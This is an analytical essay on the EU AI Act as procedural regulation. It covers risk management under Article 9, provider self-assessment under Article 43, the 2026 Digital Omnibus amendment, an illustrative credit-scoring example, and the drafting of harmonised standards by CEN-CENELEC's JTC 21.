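# The EU AI Act as procedural regulation: risk management, self-assessment and standards

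## What procedural regulation is, and how the AI Act uses the EU's product-safety model

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly in all 27 member states. The Act prohibits a short list of AI practices, places detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and leaves most other AI largely alone. Under Article 1, it aims both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act.

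Most of the AI Act's text deals with high-risk systems. For these, the legislators prescribed procedures and records. They rarely specified how a company must build a system or how many errors it may make, and they left much of the judgement about acceptable results to companies and private standards bodies. Regulators had long used this technique in other fields, and its strengths and weaknesses are fairly well known.

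### Rules about process

Procedural regulation requires an organisation to run and document a process but leaves it to decide much of the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give a standard account in *Management-Based Regulation*, which is also their term for it. They sort regulation by the stage of a company's work it intervenes in. A technology-based rule governs what the company does, for example by requiring a factory to fit a particular filter to its chimney. A performance-based rule governs the output, such as a rule that an employer must keep workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical below a limit, by whatever means it likes. A management-based rule governs the company's planning.

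Their clearest example of the last kind is food safety. Under rules the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat processor must chart its production, identify the hazards at each stage, choose the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. It must then monitor those points, correct any problems and keep records. The department publishes examples, but the processor picks the limits and doesn't need advance approval. Inspectors may read the plan and take samples, and the processor breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food.

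Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between the three depends on how easily government can measure the harm and how alike the regulated companies are. Government can set a performance standard where it can measure the harm, and it can prescribe the technology where companies are alike and their technology is stable. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. High-risk AI seems to fit that description, because one set of requirements covers both software that marks exams and software inside medical devices, the technology changes from year to year, and harms such as discrimination are hard to measure from outside the company.

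However, although companies know more than regulators about their own risks, they have no strong motive to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. In their earlier working paper *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described the approach as moving policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated company. Whether the public benefits depends on whether the regulator can make companies include public goals in their plans and then carry out those plans.

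Under a procedural law in Massachusetts, heavy users of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they need not follow the plan, and the public is not allowed to see it. The AI Act is stricter about implementation, since a provider must put its risk management system into practice and maintain it as well as write it down. On public access, the Act is closer to the Massachusetts law. The American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), point out that the Act's extensive documentation goes to government bodies, while the public gets only a database of registered systems.

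The legal theorist Teubner proposed a more ambitious version of the idea in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), written at a time of disenchantment with the regulatory state. He contrasted formal law, which applies universal rules, with the substantive law of the welfare state, which pursues specific goals in concrete situations. He argued that modern society consists of semi-autonomous spheres too complex for law to steer directly. He expected a third type to emerge, "reflexive law", which would no longer be responsible for outcomes and would only set up and correct "democratic self-regulatory mechanisms".

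Blankenburg replied in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that, historically, new procedures have repeatedly brought more substantive rules instead of replacing them. The AI Act gives his view some support, because the Commission has already requested a series of technical standards to fill in the Act's procedural articles. The word "democratic" in Teubner's formula may not fit the Act either, since most of its procedures for high-risk systems run inside a single company.

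Julia Black's two-part article on the turn to procedure, *Proceduralising regulation* (2000, 2001), is about participation. The first part begins by distinguishing a "thin" form of proceduralisation from a "thick" one, in which the people concerned deliberate together. Black warns that the thick form takes more than bringing people together, because they argue in different terms and accept different things as proof. Somebody may have to translate between them, and Black leaves open whether regulators can or should do it.

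### The New Legislative Framework

The AI Act's procedures come from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product-safety law. The EU set it out in 2008, building on its 1985 "New Approach", and applies it to goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

For lifts, legislators first set essential requirements, which are broad and contain little technical detail. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write harmonised standards that supply the detail. A manufacturer who follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the lift meets the requirements the standard covers. Before sale, the lift must also undergo a conformity assessment. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this alone or brings in a notified body, usually a private certification firm that a member state has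 authorised. The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking and may sell the lift anywhere in the EU. Public authorities are involved mainly after this point, when market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order their correction, withdrawal or recall.

Decision 768/2008, one of the framework's founding texts, gives the reason for this order. The manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and so "is best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure", which should remain the manufacturer's obligation alone. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency makes its own assessment before anyone may sell the drug.

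The premise is Coglianese and Lazer's argument from information, and it is persuasive for lifts. It is weaker for a system that ranks job applicants. The maker knows the model, but whether the ranking treats people fairly also depends on who applies and how the employer uses the scores. Kaminski and Selbst object that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys when many are bureaucratic systems for making decisions. They add that the usual question in EU law is whether someone has violated a right, not whether harm stays below some tolerable level. The EU's data protection bodies made a related complaint about the original proposal, which required only makers to reduce risk. Legislators responded by requiring certain users to assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27).

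### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under the first, which relies on existing product law, a system is high-risk if it is a product listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can add uses within these areas without a full legislative procedure.

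Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use, not their technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AI agents, most of which share the same basic design. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, and so is one that assesses creditworthiness. A customer service agent that answers questions and processes refunds is not, unless a company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

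Under Article 6(3), providers of some Annex III systems assess for themselves whether the high-risk procedures apply. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but nobody checks the conclusion beforehand.

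Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that buys and uses it is a deployer. An employer that builds and uses its own tool is both.

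### How far the label fits

Calling the Act procedural regulation is an interpretation, since none of its articles describes it that way. Kaminski and Selbst prefer to call it a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a softer interior of technical standards. Still, "procedural" describes much of the high-risk chapter well. Article 9 requires a risk management system, Article 11 technical documentation, Article 12 automatic logs, and Article 17 a quality management system with written policies on matters from design control to incident reporting. Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, which providers of most Annex III systems carry out alone. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs (Article 26).

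Other requirements concern results. Kaminski and Selbst include here Article 15, which requires a system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 10, which requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. They read Article 9 as a mixture of procedure and results, since its steps must bring the remaining risk down to an "acceptable" level. An authority could find that a provider has broken these obligations even if its paperwork is perfect. But the obligations set no numerical thresholds, so the provider is the first to decide what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean for a given system, with or without a standard to follow.

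A few provisions are not procedural at all. Article 14(5) prescribes a technique by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The clearest example is Article 5, which prohibits practices including social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Elected legislators decided themselves to ban these practices, and a company cannot make them lawful by documenting them.

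Even so, the newest prohibition is partly procedural. In 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban on systems designed to do this is unconditional, apart from narrow legal defences. If a system can generate such material but wasn't designed to, the ban applies when the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider of a general image generator therefore complies with Article 5 by managing a risk, much as it would under Article 9.

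### The 2026 amendment and the dates

The amendment is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Its main effect was to delay some of the Act's rules. The rules for Annex III systems, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, now apply from 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

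Other parts of the Act already apply: the original prohibitions since 2 February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, most remaining provisions since 2 August 2026, and the new prohibitions since 2 December 2026. But as of December 2026, no provider is yet legally required to follow the high-risk procedures. Some will not be required to until long after 2027, because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

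The amendment's changes to the procedural articles themselves are modest.

| Article | Subject | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | High-risk classification | Components used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety |
| 9 | Provider's risk management | None |
| 17 | Provider's quality management | The rule that effort may vary with company size now names small and mid-sized companies |
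| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployers may reuse or refer to parts of their data protection assessment |
| 40 | Harmonised standards | The Commission must request standards that serve the Act and product law together |
| 41 | Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards | None |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | AI in a regulated product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body |
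| 49 | Registration | Text unchanged, but providers using the Article 6(3) exit file less information |

The last change is small, but outsiders will find it harder to learn why a provider considers its system not to be high-risk. Providers no longer file the short summary of their reasons, among other items, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The legal scholar Raposo wrote in September, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes to the procedures cosmetic. She is largely right about the procedures, because a provider preparing for December 2027 faces nearly the same tasks as one preparing for August 2026.

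Besides the postponements, the European Union moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must now write equivalent ones into machinery law. It also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy, which moves the duty from requiring a result towards requiring a process. The largest change may come by 2 August 2027, the deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those areas, the Commission can limit the Act's own requirements, including those of Article 9.

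## Risk management and self-assessment by the provider

The main procedure for providers of high-risk systems is the risk management system in Article 9, which they must review and update throughout the AI system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text after the 2026 amendment, sets out the steps. The example used here is a hypothetical software firm that sells banks a system for scoring loan applicants.

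### The steps of Article 9

The firm starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose to health, safety and fundamental rights when banks use it for its intended purpose. These risks would include wrongly refusing credit to creditworthy people, and doing so more often in some groups than in others.

The firm then estimates and evaluates the risks under intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A landlord might use the scores to choose tenants, for instance, or a bank might apply them to small businesses when the firm designed them for individuals. Once the system is on the market, the firm must also evaluate any other risks that appear in the data it collects through post-market monitoring, which tracks how the system performs in use.

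Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider is therefore not responsible for everything that a customer, such as a bank, does with the system. Read literally, however, the limit also excludes serious risks that no reasonable design change or warning would reduce.

Next, the firm must eliminate or reduce the risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", for example by dropping an input that penalises one group without improving predictions. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as human review of borderline refusals. It also gives banks the information they need and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 reserves controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated", which implies that design comes first. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI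 Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, claims instead that Article 9 does not rank these measures and that only the technical standards do.

Before selling the system, the firm must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups.

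Finally, the measures must be such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who makes that judgement.

### Who decides what is acceptable

In practice the provider decides, at least at first, whether the residual risk is acceptable. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard on Article 9 (prEN 18228), leaves the evaluation of residual risk to the provider. The draft's scope requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

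Clause 4.4 deals with those criteria. Its headings list general requirements, a process for setting and updating the criteria for individual residual risks, and a separate process for the overall residual risk. Clause 10 covers the evaluation of the overall risk. Treating the overall risk separately is sensible, because several risks that are each acceptable may together be too large. According to VDE, a provider that finds the overall risk unacceptable may not put the system on the market. The free previews of the draft end among the definitions, so a consumer group that wants to know how demanding clause 4.4 is has to buy the full draft from a standards body.

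iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a standards seller's preview of the same draft, defines an acceptable risk as one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but a company works out what those values are. A note to another definition calls consultation "useful" when setting criteria, and recital 65 of the Act says providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". Neither requires the company to ask loan applicants, for example, what risks they would accept.

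Before the standard existed, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that even "technical" safety standards involve value-laden choices about how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, also argued before then that such judgements need guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the Act's approach to risk as a compromise between protecting rights and gaining the benefits of AI, and notes that legislators moved away from a broader approach centred on whether society finds AI acceptable. The draft standard reintroduces society's values but leaves the provider to interpret them.

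Fundamental rights make the judgement harder. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as product-safety engineers have long done, but extends "harm" to include any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no detriment. Reading someone's data without consent, for example, interferes with their privacy whether or not any damage follows. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit on certain conditions. For an absolute right, it makes little sense to ask what rate of interference is acceptable.

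Annex C of the draft addresses this problem. The German edition, DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has a fuller table of contents, which shows that the annex covers who is legally bound to respect a right, how far the protection extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference when setting acceptability criteria. However, the annex is "informative", which means it offers guidance that a provider need not follow to comply with the standard.

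In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft standard as containing methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, and noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope published in May no longer mentions such methods and states that the standard does not specify such levels. This may be mostly a change of wording, since clause 4.4 still contains a process for setting criteria, but the new wording makes it clearer who sets them. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft, began on 7 May. DIN's edition of 11 September reproduces the same draft, and iTeh lists publication of the final standard for 30 March 2027.

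### The same procedure with different results

Some invented figures show how much depends on the criteria. Suppose the software firm tests its system on 100,000 creditworthy loan applicants, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. The system wrongly refuses 4% of group A, or 3,200 people, and 7% of group B, or 1,400 people. At group A's rate, it would have wrongly refused 800 people in group B, which is 600 fewer.

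Whether the system passes depends on the criterion the firm chose before the test:

| Criterion (invented) | Result of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals overall at most 5% | 4.6% | Pass |
| Gap between the groups at most 4 percentage points | 3 points | Pass |
| Gap between the groups at most 2 percentage points | 3 points | Fail |
| Group B's rate at most 1.5 times group A's | 1.75 times | Fail |

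The system, the test and the paperwork are the same in every row. The firm could defend each criterion in writing, yet even under the 2-point limit, group B could have 400 more wrongful refusals than it would at group A's rate. The choice of metric matters as much as the limit, because a firm that looks only at the overall rate will not notice a gap between the groups.

Article 9 offers some protection against abuse by requiring the firm to define its thresholds in advance, so the firm cannot lawfully see a 3-point gap and then set a 4-point limit. But Article 9 does not stop it from choosing 4 points at the start. The firm must also estimate some of the figures, since nobody can observe whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

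Defenders of the Act can reply that other laws also limit what the firm can accept. EU law prohibits racial and sex discrimination in access to services, including loans. This covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the business cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. If group B is an ethnic minority, a court could find a 3-point gap unlawful even though the firm's criterion allowed 4. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also prohibited discrimination in the conditions for granting consumer credit on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, religion and disability.

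Under Article 79, market surveillance authorities evaluate systems that they have reason to believe present a risk, and they can use their usual powers against those that break the rules. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk, even if the provider has judged the residual risk acceptable.

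The reply is right about the law, and it refutes the strongest version of the criticism, that a company can make any result lawful by documenting it. It is less convincing about practice. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, not the approval rates for the two groups. Nobody can say which 600 of the 1,400 people in group B would have got a loan at group A's rate. An authority can demand the firm's test results, but it first needs a reason to look. Neither discrimination law nor the Act contains a figure in percentage points, so any argument is likely to start from the firm's own criterion.

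### Self-assessment under Article 43

Before selling its product, the firm must show that the product meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, not only Article 9. Article 43 prescribes internal control, with no role for a notified body, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit scoring but not biometrics.

Annex VI describes internal control in less than a page. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the system and keeps the documents for ten years. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the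 assessment.

The quality management system in Article 17 has thirteen components, including a strategy for complying with the Act, an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and the risk management system of Article 9. The firm therefore sets its own criterion for wrongful refusals, tests the AI system against it, and then confirms that it has proper procedures for doing both.

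How rigorous a self-assessment is depends on what the provider checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and sorts them into controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, while five of the seven on robustness are tests, such as deliberately attacking the system or feeding it extreme cases. This mapping is a non-binding proposal. Article 9 requires some kind of testing, but Annex VI prescribes no particular test, so a thorough provider and a lazy one could both complete the procedure on paper.

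Providers of biometric systems may have to use a notified body. If a provider has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, it may choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. If no such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not applied the standards in full, it must use a notified body. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and may test the AI system directly if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

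AI in regulated products goes through the conformity assessment required by the law for that sector. For example, the maker of a medical device with an AI component uses the assessment in medical device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies already working under that law will often carry it out.

### Will anyone need the notified bodies?

The Commission's 2021 proposal devoted pages to setting up notified bodies for AI, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found "almost no situations" in which a provider would need one. Only biometric systems required them, at first only those for remote identification, and only until harmonised standards or common specifications existed. Since the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the Act applied, they concluded that providers might never need an AI-specific notified body.

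The final Act partly addresses the objections to self-assessment. The biometric area in Annex III now also covers emotion recognition and systems that categorise people by sensitive characteristics, so more providers could need a notified body. But once standards covering the requirements are available, a provider that applies them in full can still assess itself. The Commission may, but does not have to, extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

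Biometric providers may still be able to assess themselves, as predicted, and the 2026 amendment has made that more likely. Had the high-risk rules applied in August 2026 as planned, these providers would have needed notified bodies because the risk management standard would not have been finished. The delay to December 2027 gives the standards writers more time to finish it. If they miss that date too, biometric providers will need notified bodies after all.

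Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that without notified bodies, regulators lose a source of information about what providers are doing. Notified bodies explain rules to companies and report back to regulators and standard-setters on how the rules work in practice. But they also see problems with relying on notified bodies. Providers choose their own, and outsiders know little about what these bodies do, partly because they often outsource the work. A notified body assessing the credit-scoring system could challenge a 4-point criterion, but it would have no official figure to replace it with.

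### A trial of self-certification

Evidence on how self-assessment works under the Act is scarce, because no provider has to do it yet. The closest evidence is a small Austrian trial. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the facial emotion recognition in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's expression. No harmonised standard was available, so they used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works as a detailed questionnaire covering six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed two of these, reliability and fairness.

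They first rebuilt the installation's original open-source model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time. They found a worse problem only by testing the model, because the documented accuracy did not reveal it. The model's average confidence was about 27%, when pure guessing among four emotions would give 25%. They also could not assess fairness, because the training images came with no information on race, gender or age.

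The team then built a larger model, added images and used software to label the people in them by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their 60% minimum, although they measured it on a different mix of images. Confidence rose to 79%. The model was right for nearly 70% of white faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces. The team called the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable without citing an outside limit. Accuracy was only 46% for people over 70. They did not fix this because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they noted that other uses would require a fix. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

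The trial supports both sides of the argument about procedure. The questionnaire led the team to find faults that the existing documentation had concealed, and they ended up with a better model, which is the benefit Coglianese and Lazer hope for when companies have to plan. But the pass also depended on the team's own view of what gap was tolerable, as in the credit-scoring example, and the same model would have failed under a 5-point limit.

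The assessment could not show whether self-assessment works for a commercial provider. The assessors were researchers studying the process, with no product to sell or launch date to meet, and they left out four dimensions, some of which they had rated as medium risk. Autischer and colleagues stress that passing the Fraunhofer catalogue does not establish legal compliance, because Fraunhofer completed it before the Act was final and it does not replace the Act's conformity assessment. Emotion recognition also falls under biometrics in Annex III. If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling this system would have no complete set of harmonised standards to follow. Article 43 would therefore require it to use a notified body, unless the Commission had issued common specifications.

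## Harmonised standards and who writes them

The missing standards will affect providers of every kind of high-risk system. Once the Commission has approved the standards, authorities will find it harder to prove a breach by a provider that follows them. Private organisations write the standards, so it matters how those organisations work and who takes part.

### From request to legal effect

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, to write the AI Act's harmonised standards. The two associations had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission's online questions and answers list ten areas for which it has requested standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

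Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems but have no vote and don't draft. When a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which any interested party may comment, and then normally take a formal vote. The published standard has no special legal effect at this stage.

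The Commission then reviews the text against the Act and its own request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Providers who follow a cited standard get the presumption of conformity under Article 40. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.

The Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the credit-scoring firm from the earlier example follows a cited standard for measuring errors, a market surveillance authority may still conclude that the system is not accurate enough, but the authority has to prove that the system does not conform.

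The presumption does not replace the conformity assessment or settle questions under other laws. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building's floors and ceilings later cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The EU Court of Justice held that the presumption in EU construction law did not decide whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. By similar reasoning, a rejected loan applicant could still sue for discrimination even if the credit-scoring system met every AI standard.

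For risk management, the presumption of conformity may cover little beyond procedure. If the final standard, like the draft, sets no acceptable risk levels, a firm will gain the presumption by setting its own criteria in the prescribed way, whatever they are. An authority that considered a 4-point gap between groups too wide would have to rely on the word "acceptable" in Article 9 and would bear the burden of proof.

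### The Commission's substitute

Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". There must also be no suitable standard to cite, and none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

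The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026, after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, it told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, adds that copyright in such specifications is still unresolved, which could limit access to them.

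### Three years for the first standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The original deadline was ambitious because it allowed about two years, while the Commission puts the average time for developing a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

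In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts only "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The aim was to have the standards by the end of 2026.

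CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. But an enquiry is less useful when comments can affect only the next version. The Commission may cite the standard, and providers may rely on it, before JTC 21 answers a consumer group's objection to a clause.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was ready first. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, following Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The European Parliament's briefing records that the other standards were still in development that month. The risk management standard is due for publication at the end of March 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about five months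 to apply it before the rules for Annex III systems take effect.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer route to conformity with the Act, especially Article 17 on quality management. Its legal effect is less clear. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity under Article 40 as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which do not cover quality management. But the Commission has also considered whether another standard could give a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently thinks one is possible. A court may have to settle the point. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, and a company can follow it fully without showing anything about its system's error rate.

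### Are standards the real rules?

In their 2021 paper, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". They argue that essential requirements are often too vague for a company to apply directly. Companies may interpret the requirements themselves, but most will follow a standard because it is cheaper and safer. Private bodies write these standards, with little participation from the people whose rights are at stake. On this view, the EU has handed rule-making to organisations without democratic control, possibly unlawfully.

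Events since 2021 largely support the claim about vagueness. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the high-risk rules instead of telling providers to work from the articles alone. The claim is weaker for the procedural articles, because Article 9 lists the required steps and Article 17 the required components, and a provider can follow both without a standard. Providers mainly need help with words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". So far, however, the company rather than the standards body has decided what risk is acceptable.

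The claim that standards are voluntary only in theory also holds up fairly well. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius relied partly on a clause in the 2021 proposal requiring providers to consider relevant standards even if they chose their own way to comply. The final Act has no such clause and refers only to the generally acknowledged state of the art (Article 8), but providers still have incentives to use standards. A provider that follows cited standards shifts the burden of proof, and if it sells biometric systems it can avoid a notified body. A large company might still prefer to defend its own method, but a small one probably could not afford to.

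### Who sits on JTC 21

The Commission holds no official statistics on the interests represented in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, did its own count and found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google had at least 13 members between them, about as many as all civil society organisations combined.

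In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This result and the campaigners' count may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. Of the 143 people in the campaigners' count, 65 were outside companies and consultancies, so there would be a non-business majority if just seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent. But a consultant may well have AI companies as clients.

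Outsiders cannot easily check either count, because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Even the Commission officials with access can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants must also not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information not in the official minutes.

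Some organisations take part meaningfully in writing the standards, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that consumer groups and affected communities would be able to. EU law recognises four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and the EU helps to fund them. The consumer body, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 and leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, although its members' interests may be closer to those of AI providers than to those of loan applicants.

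However, the national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations struggle with long and costly procedures, and that they believe uneven participation at national level weakens their influence. The criticism that public participation is weak is therefore too sweeping for consumer groups and trade unions, but it remains fair for most of the people whom AI systems will assess.

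### The courts and the Ombudsman

The legal objection goes back to *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court of Justice limited the power of European authorities to delegate wide discretion to private bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the EU might have delegated its powers unlawfully if standards bodies were free from judicial scrutiny, but that the product-safety model relied on that freedom. They thought the Court was slowly moving towards scrutinising these bodies, and cited *Fra.bo* (2012), in which the Court applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private German body that certified pipe fittings.

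In *James Elliott*, the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court may interpret it. It also pointed to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The ruling supports the view that standards are in effect legal rules, but it weakens the claim that delegating their drafting to standards bodies is unlawful, because both a court and a public institution can examine the standards.

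*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after the Commission refused, on copyright grounds, to give two non-profit organisations four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. Under the ruling, anyone may now request EN 18286 from the Commission. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because these have no legal effect and disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On that view, apart from the public enquiry, people have no right to see a standard while they can still influence it.

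Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce. When the Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott*, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content.

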